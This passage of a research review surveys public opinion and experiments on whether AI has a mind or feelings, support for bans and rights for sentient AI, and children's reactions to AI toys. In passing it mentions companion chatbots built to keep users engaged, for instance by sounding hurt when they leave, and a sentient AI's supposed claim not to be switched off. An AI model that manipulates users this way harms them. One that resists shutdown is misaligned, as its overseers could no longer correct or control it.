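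In *Subjective Experience in AI Systems*, Dreksler, Caviola and colleagues (2025) instead asked 825 US adults in May 2024 to estimate the probability that some AI system already had subjective experience. They defined this as experiencing the world from a single point of view. Their definition covers seeing and hearing as well as pleasure and pain, so it is broader than sentience. The median answer was 5 percent, but the average was 16 percent because a minority gave much higher figures.

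When asked in a third way, most US participants in a study by Colombatto and Fleming (2024) attributed some possibility of consciousness to large language models, according to *AI and Consciousness* (2026). Colombatto and Fleming were also among the researchers behind the population quiz.

These results are compatible. Someone who thinks there is a 5 percent chance that ChatGPT is conscious would probably answer no to the AIMS question. She would also give the median answer in the survey by Dreksler and colleagues and belong to Colombatto and Fleming's majority. Her view could therefore be reported as evidence that people think AI is conscious or that they don't.

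People's answers also depend on which AI they are asked about. In the 2023 AIMS survey, one in five people thought that some AI was already sentient, but only one in ten thought that ChatGPT was. Those who thought some AI was sentient, but not ChatGPT, may have been thinking of a humanoid robot or a secret system in a laboratory.

Forecasts vary even more with the question. The median AIMS respondent in 2023 expected sentient AI within five years. The median respondent in Dreksler and colleagues' survey gave 2050 as the year by which AI with subjective experience was at least 50 percent likely. The AIMS figure leaves out everyone who said AI would never be sentient and counts everyone who said it already was as zero years, which makes sentient AI look closer. Many people have doubts, since Dreksler and colleagues' median respondent saw a 25 percent chance that AI would never have subjective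 experience.

### Do people who use AI more see more mind in it?

Colombatto and Fleming found that people more familiar with AI attributed more consciousness to it, according to *Attribution of consciousness to non-human animals*. The 2024 AIMS wave complicates that finding. Pauketat and colleagues questioned 1,510 adults from Prolific, a website that recruits people for studies, in addition to the representative sample. The Prolific group was more likely to have talked with a robot or AI (64 percent, compared with 29 percent of the representative sample) but less likely to believe that sentient AI already existed.

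| Belief in late 2024 | Answer | Representative sample (%) | Prolific sample (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentient AI already exists | Yes | 17 | 11 |
| | No | 45 | 64 |
| | Not sure | 38 | 25 |
| Sentient AI is possible | Yes | 35 | 41 |
| | No | 25 | 25 |
| | Not sure | 40 | 34 |

The Prolific group was a little more open to the possibility of sentient AI, but much more confident that it did not yet exist. This does not refute Colombatto and Fleming, because the two samples also differed in education, politics and religion. Within the AIMS data, people who had more contact with AI tended to show more moral concern for it, even though the Prolific group as a whole showed less. The researchers could not explain most of the gap with any characteristic they had measured.

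How people use a chatbot may matter more than how much they use it. *Digital Companionship* (2025) compared regular users of ChatGPT with users of Replika, an AI companion app. Replika users rated their chatbot's sentience 1.09 standard deviations higher, a large difference, but their trust in AI was only 0.36 standard deviations higher. Talking to a companion every day may persuade people that it feels, but people who already believe that a chatbot can feel also have more reason to choose a companion app.

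Stories and news may also shape these beliefs. In the first wave of the *Artificial Intelligence, Morality, and Sentience (AIMS) Survey* (Pauketat, Ladak and Anthis, 2022), owning a robot or AI device did not predict how much moral consideration people gave AI, but how often they read or watched material about robots and AI predicted five of the six measures. However, this was in 2021, before ChatGPT, when a typical household device was a robot vacuum cleaner or a voice assistant.

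### What changed after ChatGPT

For their *Artificial Intelligence, Morality, and Sentience (AIMS) Survey*, Pauketat, Ladak and Anthis (2023) questioned 1,232 adults in late 2021 and 1,169 in the spring of 2023, weighting the answers to match the census. OpenAI released ChatGPT between the two waves. Only nine of the 93 comparisons between the waves showed a statistically significant change. People felt more threatened by AI and saw more mind in it, especially the ability to think analytically.

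Belief that sentient AI already exists did not rise similarly. About 20 percent of Americans held it in 2023, roughly the same share as in 2021, and the fall to 17 percent in 2024 could be chance. Chatbots seem to have led more Americans to believe that machines think, but not that machines feel. This fits the distinction between agency and experience and resembles the pattern among older children, who doubt a machine's feelings more than its intelligence.

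Support for banning the development of sentient AI rose from 58 percent in 2021 to 62 percent in 2023 and 66 percent in 2024. The first increase was not statistically significant. The total rise of eight points is probably too large to be sampling error, though Pauketat and colleagues advise caution about trends from so few survey waves.

### AI researchers and the public

If beliefs about AI minds determined what people want done, groups with similar beliefs would want similar policies. Dreksler and colleagues put the same questions to 582 researchers who had published at leading AI conferences. The table's first four rows give median estimates, and the rest give the percentage who agreed.

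| Question about AI with subjective experience | US public (%) | AI researchers (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that it existed in 2024 | 5 | 1 |
| Chance that it will exist by 2034 | 30 | 25 |
| Chance that it will exist by 2100 | 60 | 70 |
| Chance that it will never exist | 25 | 10 |
| Developers should put safeguards in place now | 85 | 68 |
| Governments should regulate it now | 66 | 41 |
| It would be more dangerous to humanity than other AI | 59 | 46 |
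| Developers should never choose to build it | 41 | 17 |

The researchers and the public did not differ reliably in their overall forecasts of when AI would have subjective experience. But the public was more than twice as likely to say that developers should never build such AI. Something other than the expected date must explain most of that gap. Fear of the technology could contribute, as could the researchers' interest in continuing their own work.

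The groups also disagreed about what AI can do without an inner life. Most of the public thought an AI would need subjective experience to work as a therapist or judge, or to write a complex book. There was no task on the list that most researchers thought required it. As AI takes on such work, some people may conclude that it has feelings, and others that the work never required them.

Even people who take seriously the possibility that AI has subjective experience may not want protections for it yet. The median member of the public wanted to be about 67 percent confident that an AI had such experience before granting it any moral consideration. The same group's median estimate of the probability that any such system existed in 2024 was 5 percent.

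### How much support is there for a ban?

In the main 2023 AIMS wave, 62 percent of respondents supported "a global ban on the development of sentience in robots/AIs". Another widely quoted AIMS figure for 2023, 69 percent, appears to come from a separate survey of 1,099 adults that Pauketat, Bullock and Anthis (2023), in *Public Opinion on AI Safety*, ran between May and July. Both surveys used the same wording for the ban, but the main survey surrounded it with moral questions about sentient AI, while the second concentrated on risk and safety, with items about human extinction. Thinking about danger may have made some people more willing to support a ban, although the two samples could also have differed.

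In the second survey, 63 percent supported a ban on AI smarter than humans. The question was about "artificial general intelligence" and did not mention feelings. So in 2023 a ban on very capable AI was about as popular as a ban on sentient AI, and many people may not have distinguished sharply between the two.

Dreksler and colleagues found much less support: 31 percent of the public agreed with a government ban on AI with subjective experience, while 41 percent disagreed. Part of the difference comes from how the surveys offer and count answers. AIMS respondents choose from six levels of agreement with no middle option, and the published percentages leave out anyone who answered "no opinion". Dreksler and colleagues offered a neutral answer and "I don't know", and counted people who chose either in the total. Without those people, support for the ban rises to 43 percent (31 out of 72),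 still well short of the 66 percent in AIMS.

The rest of the gap may come from the wording, since "sentience" may bring to mind the rebellious robots of science fiction more readily than "subjective experience" does. People also seem to object less to restraint by companies than to prohibition by the state, since 41 percent of the same public sample said developers should never choose to build such systems. The choice of sample matters too. In the 2024 AIMS wave, 57 percent of the Prolific group supported the ban, nine points fewer than in the representative sample.

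### Can someone want both rights and a ban?

In the main 2023 AIMS survey, 38 percent of respondents supported legal rights for sentient AI, and 71 percent agreed that sentient AI deserves respect. Most respondents also wanted to ban the development of sentient AI. These views seem to conflict, because an effective ban would leave no sentient AI to protect.

People can consistently support both a ban on creating sentient AI and rights for any sentient AI that is created anyway, perhaps by somebody who broke the ban or did not realise what they were making. The ban is about whether anyone may create such an AI, not how people should treat it once it exists. Similarly, many people think that breeders should not produce dogs with faces so flat that they struggle to breathe, and they can also think that the dogs already born this way deserve good care.

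Concern for AI itself can justify both supporting rights for machines that suffer and opposing their creation. A company could run millions of copies of a system that suffers, perhaps without anyone noticing. The median respondent in Dreksler and colleagues' survey saw only a 60 percent chance that people would be able to tell if an AI had subjective experience. Someone who thinks suffering machines would have rights, and expects people to violate those rights, has a good reason not to want such machines built.

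People can also reach the same combination out of concern for humans. Someone who thinks sentient AI would be dangerous can want to ban it and still think torturing it would be wrong. Or they may think a sentient AI would have a claim not to be switched off, and prefer that nobody create one because that claim could conflict with human needs. Supporting a ban would conflict with supporting rights only if those rights included making more sentient AIs.

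No published table appears to show how many people support both legal rights and the ban. Because 38 percent support legal rights and 62 percent support the ban, the overlap could be anywhere from zero to 38 percent. If the two views were unrelated, it would be about 24 percent (38 percent of 62 percent). More people, 71 percent, agree with the weaker claim that sentient AI deserves respect, so at least 33 percent must both agree with that claim and support the ban. These figures are rough because each percentage leaves out people with no opinion on that item. The institute has published the raw data, so anyone could count the people who hold both views.

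The correlations suggest that concern for AI is not the usual reason for supporting a ban. Pauketat and colleagues had classified support for bans as a form of moral consideration, because a ban might prevent the suffering of sentient AI. In 2021, however, people who gave AI more moral consideration were no more or less likely to support bans. In the second 2023 survey, those who wanted a bill of rights for sentient AI tended to support bans less. But the measure of support for bans also included bans on AI-enhanced humans and robot-human hybrids. People who want a ban only to spare AI from suffering would have little reason to support those, so the measure could miss them.

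Support for AI rights also depends on which right is in question. Dreksler and colleagues found that respondents agreed more than they disagreed that AI with subjective experience should have respect, legal protection and care like that given to pets. Support was lowest for autonomy, for civil and political rights such as voting, and for computing rights such as access to energy and updates, though 49 percent of the public still agreed with computing rights. The children who met Robovie made a similar distinction. They objected to putting the robot in the closet but accepted that people could own and sell it. Respondents in the Dreksler survey also favored giving AI duties more than rights, and strong majorities wanted it to be honest and accountable for its actions.

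### Why most Americans want AI slowed

Polls from 2026 show broad support for slowing AI but little evidence that beliefs about AI minds are the reason. In October, *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) reported a poll by the Associated Press and the research centre NORC in which 64 percent of US adults said AI was developing too fast, 27 percent said the pace was about right and 8 percent said it was too slow. About eight in ten called it extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, and about as many wanted the government to prioritise protecting workers. One truck driver told the reporters he was mainly worried about job losses, including his own.

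None of these headline results is about whether AI can feel. People can want control over AI without thinking it has a mind, just as they want control over nuclear power stations.

In the September poll in CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026), most Americans worried that AI models would act on their own to harm people, but they wanted to slow development rather than stop it. Acting on its own suggests that an AI has some agency, but it does not require feelings or even a wish to hurt anyone.

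Most Americans see bad motives in AI companies. When CBS News asked in May 2026 what these companies were trying to achieve, 78 percent said they wanted to replace human workers, and the same share said they wanted more power for themselves. But 71 percent also said they were pursuing scientific and medical advances. People who think a company is seeking power have a reason to want it regulated, whatever they believe about its chatbot.

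Polling about jobs provides more direct evidence of a motive, though the evidence is correlational. In March 2026, CBS News found that more people wanted government policy to restrict AI than to promote it, and that people who expected AI to reduce the number of jobs were more likely to favour restriction. The AP-NORC respondents also thought it important to limit environmental harm.

Polls with different wording point in the same general direction. Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (2026) reports that 63 percent held this view in February, while 16 percent were not sure. Among people who had an opinion, the share was 75 percent, noticeably higher than in the AP-NORC poll, where almost everyone chose one of the three speeds. Some undecided people may choose "about right" when a poll does not offer "not sure".

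Stronger measures also attract support, depending on how pollsters describe them. The Future of Life Institute (2025), which campaigns for limits on advanced AI, found that just under two thirds of adults supported immediately pausing its development until it is proven safe. "Until it is proven safe" makes the pause sound temporary and reasonable, so this result may not conflict with CBS News' finding that people do not want to stop AI.

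### Younger and older adults

Younger and older adults disagree less about slowing AI than their different beliefs about its mind might suggest. In a YouGov poll from May and June (2026), most people in every age group said AI was moving too quickly. Twenty-eight percent of adults under 45 said it was moving at about the right pace, compared with 18 percent of older adults.

Gallup (2026) reports that Americans' attitudes to AI became less positive in 2026 after improving for two years. The change was largest among young adults, who became more sceptical about AI's effect on jobs and its overall impact. Polls conflict on which generation is more pessimistic about jobs. Quinnipiac University's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found in March that seven in ten Americans expected AI to cut jobs and that Gen Z was the most pessimistic. In May, CBS News found that most younger and older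 people expected fewer jobs, but that younger people were less likely to. Differences in question wording and age groupings may explain the conflict.

Cohn and colleagues found that older adults saw more mind in a language model than Gen Z did. If seeing a mind in AI strongly increased the wish to restrict it, we might expect older people to be much keener on slowing it down. They are only slightly keener in the YouGov poll, and they could have other reasons, such as using AI less. This is weak evidence, because separate surveys asked different people about AI's mind and its pace of development.

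### Do people who see more mind fear AI less?

Pauketat and colleagues asked the same people about both mind and risk in their second 2023 survey. Respondents rated current language models on 14 capacities, and the researchers averaged the ratings into a single score for mind. People who attributed more mind to the models were less supportive of bans and felt less threatened by AI. They also trusted AI more and cared more about its treatment.

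The mind score itself may account for much of that result. Three of the 14 capacities it covered were being friendly with humans, upholding human values and keeping to goals that are safe for humans. Anyone who thinks language models are friendly and safe will get a higher mind score and will also see less reason to ban them. The result may therefore not show that seeing a mind in AI makes people less afraid of it.

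The ratings fell into three groups. The first combined friendliness and safe goals with thinking and being rational. The second combined seeking power with having motivations and setting goals. The third, a small group, consisted of feelings and emotions. Someone who thinks AI seeks power could get the same overall score as someone who thinks it is friendly, yet want very different laws. Researchers would therefore need to compare each group of capacities separately with support for bans.

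People may also react differently to minds they perceive in today's AI than to minds they only imagine. Most members of the public surveyed by Dreksler and colleagues thought that AI with subjective experience would be more dangerous than AI without it. But someone who believes today's chatbots have feelings may have come to that view through months of pleasant conversation, while others still know machine minds only from films.

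## Does seeing a mind in AI cause support for protecting or restricting it?

Convincing adults that an AI can feel makes them care a little more about how people treat AI, but it has no consistent effect on whether they want to ban advanced AI. The evidence comes from experiments, because a survey can show that two views are correlated but not why.

A woman who talks to a companion chatbot every night might believe it has feelings and want a law against deleting such chatbots. Her survey answers would be the same under any of three explanations. Her belief may have led her to support the law. She may instead have grown fond of the chatbot first and decided later that it must feel something. Or she may be someone who sees feelings everywhere, even in her car, and hates to see anything destroyed.

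Concern for a machine can come before the belief that it has a mind. In *Features of Moral Consideration for Artificial Entities*, Ladak, Harris and Anthis describe an experiment by Tanibe and colleagues in which watching somebody help a damaged robot made people see more mind in it. There is also some evidence that a general tendency to anthropomorphize underlies both the concern and the belief. Ladak and colleagues cite research in which people who anthropomorphized more were also more likely to think it wrong to harm nonhuman things, including a chess-playing computer.

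Experiments can rule out both explanations, because researchers decide at random what people learn about an AI's mind.

### An assistant called Corion

*Mental Models of Autonomy and Sentience Shape Reactions to AI* reports four such experiments with a total of 2,702 US adults. Participants read about Corion, a fictional assistant that does calculations, searches for information and writes summaries. They then read that Corion's boss had blamed it for a mistake and made it work overtime. They rated Corion's mind from 0 to 100, and their agreement with statements about AI in general from 1 to 7. The statements covered how people should treat AI, whether fairness applies to it, whether it might harm people, and whether to ban some advanced forms of it.

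Experiment 1, with 254 participants, tested the effect of autonomy, the capacity to govern oneself. Some participants read that Corion could turn itself on at any time, and that it did so when a cool breeze blew in, then abandoned its calculations to read about wind and heat. The others read that Corion could not turn itself on and stayed off until somebody needed a calculation. Participants rated the autonomous Corion about 28 points higher for mind. Those who read about it also agreed more that AI deserves good treatment (by about 0.6 points) and that AI may be harmful (by about 0.5). Support for bans did not reliably differ between the two groups.

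Experiment 2, with 256 participants, tested sentience. This time the breeze either gave Corion intense pleasure, leaving it content for a long time, or gave it no feeling. Sentience raised the mind score by about 45 points, but views on AI in general changed much less. Sentience increased agreement that fairness applies to AI (by about 0.4 points), that AI may be harmful (0.5), and that advanced forms should be banned (0.6). Agreement that AI deserves good treatment rose by about 0.3 points, which narrowly missed statistical significance.

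Taken alone, this suggests that belief in sentient AI makes people want to restrict it. But participants also rated the sentient Corion about 37 points higher for autonomy, so they may have wanted bans because it seemed independent. Experiment 3 therefore gave each of 741 participants one of four versions of Corion: autonomous, sentient, both or neither. Experiment 4 repeated this with 1,451 participants and removed the words "autonomy" and "sentience" from the descriptions, in case the labels had influenced people.

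| Experiment | Quality tested | Mind seen in Corion | Moral concern for AI | Perceived harm from AI | Support for bans |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Autonomy | Higher | Higher | Higher | No clear change |
| 2 | Sentience | Higher | Higher on one of two measures | Higher | Higher |
| 3 | Autonomy | Higher | Higher on one of two measures | Higher | No clear change |
| 3 | Sentience | Higher | Higher | No clear change | Lower |
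| 4 | Autonomy | Higher | Higher | Higher | No clear change |
| 4 | Sentience | Higher | Higher | No clear change | No clear change |

Autonomy and sentience affected people's judgments differently. Autonomy made AI seem more harmful in all three experiments that tested it. Sentience did so only in Experiment 2, where it may have made Corion seem more harmful by making it seem autonomous. Sentience had much more influence than autonomy on how much mind people saw. In Experiment 4, it accounted for about half of the variation in those ratings, and autonomy for about a tenth.

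The two qualities had more similar effects on moral concern. In Experiment 4, each accounted for only about 2 percent of the variation in views on how people should treat AI. Concern was lowest when Corion had neither quality, and giving it both did not reliably raise concern more than giving it just one.

### Why the results on bans conflict

Belief in Corion's sentience increased support for bans in one experiment, reduced it in another and made no difference in the largest. The researchers suggest that news about AI after ChatGPT's release may have changed people's reactions between Experiments 2 and 3. Chance is a simpler explanation, because the first two effects were small and only modestly significant.

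The questions about bans also had little to do with Corion. One asked about a global ban on developing AI-enhanced humans, and a person could decide that an office assistant has feelings without changing their mind about that ban. Another asked about banning the development of sentience, but the results were similar when the researchers left that question out.

People who thought AI was harmful were more likely to support bans, with correlations between 0.45 and 0.58 across the four experiments. Autonomy increased perceived harm but did not reliably increase support for bans. Perceived harm may still affect support for bans, because the expected effect was small. In Experiment 4, autonomy raised perceived harm by only about a tenth of a standard deviation (a measure of how much people differ). Even if the whole correlation of 0.58 came from perceived harm causing support for bans, that increase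 would raise support by only about 0.06 standard deviations. An experiment with 1,451 people could easily miss an effect that small.

The descriptions were also more extreme than anything people learn about real AI. Participants read either that Corion had rich emotions or that it had none, whereas ChatGPT's users must judge for themselves. Outside the laboratory, people's beliefs probably differ less and are less certain, so the effects on moral concern may be smaller too.

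### Which features make it seem wrong to harm an AI?

A robot with a human face may also talk, express emotions and keep people company, so it is hard to know which feature makes people want to protect it. Ladak, Harris and Anthis (2024), in *Which Artificial Intelligences Do People Care About Most?*, separated the effects of 11 features with a conjoint experiment, a method from market research in which people choose between descriptions that vary in several ways.

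Each of the 1,163 US participants saw descriptions of 13 pairs of artificial beings and chose which one in each pair it would be more wrong to harm. That gave 30,238 descriptions in total. Each participant saw seven of the 11 features, and a computer randomly set the level of each feature, for example whether the being expressed emotions "not at all", "somewhat" or "to a great extent".

Participants chose beings that expressed strong emotions about 61 percent of the time and beings that expressed none about 39 percent of the time. Because the beings' features were randomized, human-like bodies and every other feature were about equally common in both groups, so they could not explain the difference.

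| Feature | Comparison | Increase in chance of being chosen (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Acts on moral judgments | Great extent vs. not at all | 23.7 |
| Expresses emotions | Great extent vs. not at all | 22.1 |
| Recognizes emotions | Great extent vs. not at all | 18.4 |
| Cooperates with humans | Great extent vs. not at all | 17.6 |
| Human-like body | vs. no body | 15.9 |
| Tries to avoid damage | Great extent vs. not at all | 12.2 |
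| Uses human language | Great extent vs. not at all | 11.3 |
| Autonomy | Great extent vs. not at all | 10.6 |
| Companionship as its purpose | vs. other purposes | 8.2 to 11.5 |
| Complex program | Great extent vs. not at all | 9.1 |
| Intelligence | Great extent vs. somewhat | 8.4 |

Acting on moral judgments and expressing emotions mattered most. Moral judgment had a slightly larger effect, but the difference could be chance. Its effect is surprising if people protect whatever they think can feel, because in the 2007 survey of 13 characters, moral capacities belonged to agency, while reluctance to harm a character depended mainly on experience.

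Ladak and colleagues think this is because people find AI threatening and care most about machines that seem to mean well. Four of the five strongest features help an AI get on with people. But in their earlier account of the same experiment, they concluded that people care more about machines that seem more human. The results fit both explanations, because a being that recognizes emotions and acts on moral judgments seems both kind and human. To tell the explanations apart, the researchers would need to include features that are human but unpleasant, such as spite.

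The experiment cannot show how much protection people want for AI, because participants had to choose one being from every pair. Even someone who saw nothing wrong with destroying any robot would have had to make 13 choices. The descriptions also covered behaviour, such as expressing emotions, but not whether the being felt anything. Some participants may have inferred real feelings, while others may have preferred expressive machines.

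Choices that cost people money are more convincing evidence. *Perception of experience influences altruism and perception of agency influences trust* (2024) reports experiments in which people played a dictator game with bots, like the one in which children gave tokens to a robot, and a trust game, in which a player hands over money and hopes the partner will return some. The researchers varied the bot's appearance in one experiment and described its capacities in the other. People were more generous to a bot when they saw more capacity to feel in it, and trusted it more when they saw more capacity to think and plan. These results support a causal link between believing a bot can feel and being kind to it, although sharing money with a bot is very different from supporting legal protection for it.

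### Machines that seem to feel can be unsettling

People may be kinder to a machine that seems to feel and still wish that nobody had built it. In 1970, Mori suggested that people like robots more as the robots become more human-like, until the close likeness becomes disturbing. This dip in liking is called the uncanny valley. Gray and Wegner (2012), in *Feeling robots and human zombies*, proposed that such robots disturb people because the robots appear to have feelings.

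In the first experiment, 120 people watched a 12-second video of Kaspar, a robot with a lifelike face. Some saw it from the front and others from behind, where only wires and electrical parts were visible. The front view produced slightly more unease (1.77 compared with 1.32 on a scale from 1 to 5). It also made people think the robot was more able to feel, but not more able to plan.

A second experiment left out the face. Each of 45 people read one description of a supercomputer, which could feel hunger and fear, could plan and control itself, or was just very powerful. Unease averaged 3.27 for the computer that could feel, 1.36 for the one that could plan and 1.22 for the ordinary one. With only about 15 people in each group, the exact figures are uncertain, but the difference is very large. Hunger is especially strange in a computer, so one that felt only joy might have been less disturbing.

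In a third experiment, with 44 participants, a man who could not feel pain, pleasure or fear caused more unease (2.88) than a man who could not plan (1.98) or a normal man (1.88). Minds that break people's expectations therefore seem to disturb them, whether in a feeling machine or an unfeeling person.

Appel, Izydorczyk and colleagues (2020) found a similar order in online experiments about a new generation of robots. Participants considered the robots eeriest when they could feel, less eerie when they could plan, and least eerie when they were only tools.

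These results differ from those for Corion, where autonomy was the more reliable source of perceived harm. People can find a machine creepy without thinking it dangerous. A computer that gets hungry is disturbing even if it does nothing. An assistant that ignores its instructions could do damage whether or not it feels anything. People who want to restrict AI because it is dangerous may therefore care more about its independence than its feelings.

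### Younger children's different reaction

Young children who see a mind in a robot tend to find it less creepy. In *Creepiness Creeps In*, Brink, Gray and Wellman (2019) showed similar videos of Kaspar to 240 children aged 3 to 18, most of them at a museum in Michigan. The children said whether the robot was nice or creepy and whether it made them feel happy or weird. They also answered questions about its mind, such as whether it could think for itself or feel pain.

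Among four-year-olds, seeing more of a mind in the robot was strongly linked to finding it less creepy (an estimated standardized coefficient of −0.55). The link weakened to −0.23 at age nine and was no longer statistically reliable from age ten. By 16 the coefficient was positive, at 0.23, but this could have been chance because few participants were that old. At age nine, children also began to find Kaspar's human-like face reliably creepier than its wiring.

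The researchers' statistical model assumed a steady change with age, so the result does not show that children suddenly change at nine. Nine is the age at which the difference between the two views became large enough to detect. The researchers also acknowledge that their data are correlational. A four-year-old may credit a robot with a mind because she likes it, as she might with a favourite toy.

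Because of this reversal, even if a childhood belief about robots lasts into adulthood, researchers cannot assume that the attitude that went with it lasts too. A girl might believe at four that robots have feelings and find that comforting, then still believe it at 30 and find it disturbing. Brink and colleagues suggest that this unease may disappear if children grow up with human-like robots and come to expect them to have minds.

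### AI as a threat to human uniqueness

A machine with a mind may also trouble people because it makes humans seem less special. Ferrari, Paladino and Jetten, in *Blurring human-machine distinctions*, argue that robots that seem too similar to humans blur the boundary between the two, which makes people worry about the technology's effect on humans. This threat differs from a practical one, such as losing a job to a factory robot, which need not resemble a person. A robot poet might make people wonder what is distinctive about being human even if it threatened nobody's income.

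In *Can we control it?* (Złotowski, Yogeeswaran and Bartneck, 2017), describing a robot as autonomous made people feel that it threatened human uniqueness and identity as well as safety and resources, according to the summary in *Mental Models of Autonomy and Sentience Shape Reactions to AI*. The description also increased support for halting robotics research. This conflicts with the Corion experiments, where autonomy did not affect support for bans. The results may differ because participants in *Can we control it?* judged research on the same kind of machine they had just read about.

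People can also respond to the threat by changing their idea of what makes someone human. Stanford's business school describes an experiment by Monin and Santoro in which about 800 people read an article about either advances in AI or the remarkable attributes of trees. Those who read about AI rated qualities such as personality, morality and relationships as more essential to being human than those who read about trees did. *Our tools redefine what it means to be us* (2025) reports experiments with 920 participants, in which people who saw more agency in robots considered agency less important to being human.

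Someone who responds this way may feel no need to restrict AI, because she can accept that a machine reasons better than she does and decide that reasoning was never the important part of being human. But if she comes to define humans by their feelings, a machine that seems to feel may threaten her more than before. None of these experiments followed people long enough to see whether that happens.

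Studies of this threat also face the problem of causal order. *Anthropomorphic cueing, social evaluation, and threat in stated willingness to collaborate* reports six studies of whether people would work with AI. One tested whether a threat to uniqueness changed people's response to human-like robots, but the researchers measured the threat only after participants had said whether they would work with the robots. They therefore describe the result as correlational, since people who had just rejected a robot may have reported feeling threatened to explain their choice.

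### From attitudes to laws

The Corion experiments measured support for broad global bans, not for actual laws. A real law would specify which companies it covers, who enforces it and what it costs. A person might support a ban in a survey but oppose it after learning that it would close a local employer.

Research on rights has a similar gap. Ladak and colleagues cite an experiment by Lima and colleagues in which describing AIs and robots as fully autonomous made people more willing to grant them rights. *Mental Models of Autonomy and Sentience Shape Reactions to AI* gives free speech as an example of such a right. It is easier to support a right in principle than to decide whether a chatbot's free speech should stop its owner from editing what it says.

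Dreksler and colleagues asked about a more practical decision, whether to support a tech company's hypothetical AI project. Among AI researchers who read the basic version, 54 percent supported the project and 20 percent opposed it. The experiment tested whether safeguards affect support by varying them across versions. Because the AI had subjective experience in every version, the results can't show whether belief in the AI's mind affects support.

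A direct test would give people different information about an AI's mind, then ask them about two bills. One might require companies to preserve old chatbots instead of deleting them, at a cost of five dollars a month to each user. The other might require a government licence to train new ones. Participants could also choose whether to send a message to their representative. If people who read that the AI has feelings supported the first bill more than other participants did, but not the second, this would show that seeing a mind in AI leads people to want to protect it but not to restrict it.

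### How weak links multiply

Even if seeing a mind in AI affects adults' policy views, childhood beliefs could have only a small influence on those views by shaping adult beliefs. Suppose that children who differ by one standard deviation in how much mind they see in machines differ by 0.3 standard deviations as adults, and that a difference of one standard deviation among adults changes support for a law by 0.3 standard deviations. A difference of one standard deviation in childhood would then change adult support by 0.3 × 0.3, or 0.09 standard deviations, through adult beliefs.

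These figures are hypothetical, but they show how quickly an influence can shrink. If half of all adults supported the law, about 54 percent of those whose childhood belief was one standard deviation above average would support it. Childhood belief would account for less than 1 percent of the variation in support. Researchers would need to follow nearly 1,000 people from childhood to have an 80 percent chance of detecting the link.

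The second figure may be too high. In Experiment 2, sentience raised the mind people perceived in Corion by 2.14 standard deviations and support for bans by 0.30, or about 0.14 per standard deviation of perceived mind. Using 0.14 instead of 0.3 gives an effect of about 0.04. The later experiments give no reason to expect even that much, though a lifelong belief about AI in general might matter more than a few minutes of reading about one assistant.

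The multiplication also covers only one path. A child's fondness for a robot might influence her politics later, whatever she comes to believe about its mind. Paths can cancel out, too. Seeing a mind in AI might make people more afraid of it, raising support for a ban by 0.09, but also fonder of it, lowering support by the same amount. The total effect would then be zero, even though childhood belief had influenced support through both fear and fondness.

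## What harm can mistaken intuitions do, and what can be done about it?

Mistaken intuitions about machine minds can do harm even if they have little influence on the law. A girl might tell a talking toy things she tells nobody else because she believes it is her friend. Someone who makes the opposite mistake might torment a machine that could suffer. *The Full Rights Dilemma for A.I. Systems of Debatable Personhood* (Schwitzgebel, 2023) describes the choice society faces over any AI that might or might not be a person. Treating it as a person could mean sacrificing human interests for something with no interests worth the sacrifice, while refusing could mean doing it a terrible wrong.

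| Possible harm | Error behind it | Observed or feared |
|---|---|---|
| Telling a machine private things | Seeing a mind that is absent | Children have told toys about their feelings; lasting harm is feared |
| Emotional dependence | Seeing a mind that is absent | Reported in some teenagers; feared in young children |
| Commercial manipulation | Seeing a mind that is absent | Companion products that hold users' attention exist; the effect on young children is feared |
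| Protecting machines at people's expense | Seeing a mind that is absent | Feared |
| Cruelty to a machine that can suffer | Denying a mind that is present | Feared, and no agreed test could detect it |

The most serious reported cases involve teenagers. City & State (2026) reports that a supporter of new rules in New York referred to teen suicides linked to troubling conversations with AI. Such cases cannot show how common dependence is, or whether the teenagers thought the chatbot had feelings. People can become attached without that belief; children, for example, may see robots as potential friends even if they know the machines' limits.

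Commercial manipulation is more clearly linked to people's belief that machines have minds. New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, says AI companions store users' preferences and companies design them to keep users engaged (WSHU, 2025). A company that profits from long conversations has a reason to make its chatbot sound hurt when the user leaves. This probably works best on users who at least half believe the chatbot will miss them.

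Other dangers of AI toys have little to do with intuitions about minds. *Five biggest toys banned for children in New York* (Giella, 2026) reports that the consumer group U.S. PIRG tested seven AI toys, and that studies have found such toys can record voices when not in use. In tests described in Scottish Legal News' *And finally… toy story*, some toys gave advice on finding matches and knives. A child who thinks of the toy as a gadget can still follow that advice, and the toy can still record what she says.

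### Two small studies of AI toys

Gabbo is a soft toy made by Curio that contains a chatbot. The University of Cambridge's *Report calls for AI toy safety standards to protect young children* describes how researchers filmed 14 children playing with it at London children's centres, then interviewed each child and a parent. According to Sim's *AI-Powered Toys Spark Child ‘Psychological Safety’ Concerns*, the children were three to five years old.

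Some children hugged and kissed Gabbo and said they loved it. When a five-year-old did so, Gabbo replied with a reminder to "ensure interactions adhere to the guidelines provided". A three-year-old said, "I'm sad", but Gabbo misheard and answered that it was a happy little bot and wanted to keep the fun going. When another three-year-old offered it an imaginary present, it said it couldn't open the present and changed the subject. Several children became visibly frustrated when it did not seem to listen.

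Emily Goodacre, one of the researchers, worries that children may take their feelings to a toy instead of an adult and get comfort from neither. The researchers observed the toy replying poorly, but they did not observe children turning away from their parents. Goodacre also acknowledges that children's affection for the toy may simply reflect their imaginations. Children hug ordinary teddy bears too, so to find out what the chatbot adds, researchers would need to give some children a Gabbo that cannot talk.

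Older children behaved differently in a University of Washington study, in which eight children aged 6 to 11 played with three Curio toys in the summer of 2025. UW News' *Curiosity, frustration and antipathy* (2026) reports that the children first asked the toys' names and tickled their toes, and were delighted when one toy said its favourite number was seven. But the toys often handled more complex questions badly, and one child complained that a toy "didn't listen to me like 26 million times". The children began calling the toys "ugly" and "evil" and joked about throwing them in the ocean.

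The children who insulted the toys may still have thought the toys had minds. A child who calls a toy evil and means it is implying that the toy has intentions. The children may also have been joking, or testing what the toys would say. The 8- and 9-year-olds who defended the robot Momo in Shen's study seem kinder, but they were judging a stranger who hit a robot, while these children were dealing with toys that kept ignoring them.

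Differences in the studies' settings, tasks and toys could explain why children seemed to love AI toys at four but dislike them by nine, although such a change would also fit the decline in mind attribution with age. Frustration may even keep children from becoming dependent on a toy, in which case one that responds better to what they say could carry a greater risk.

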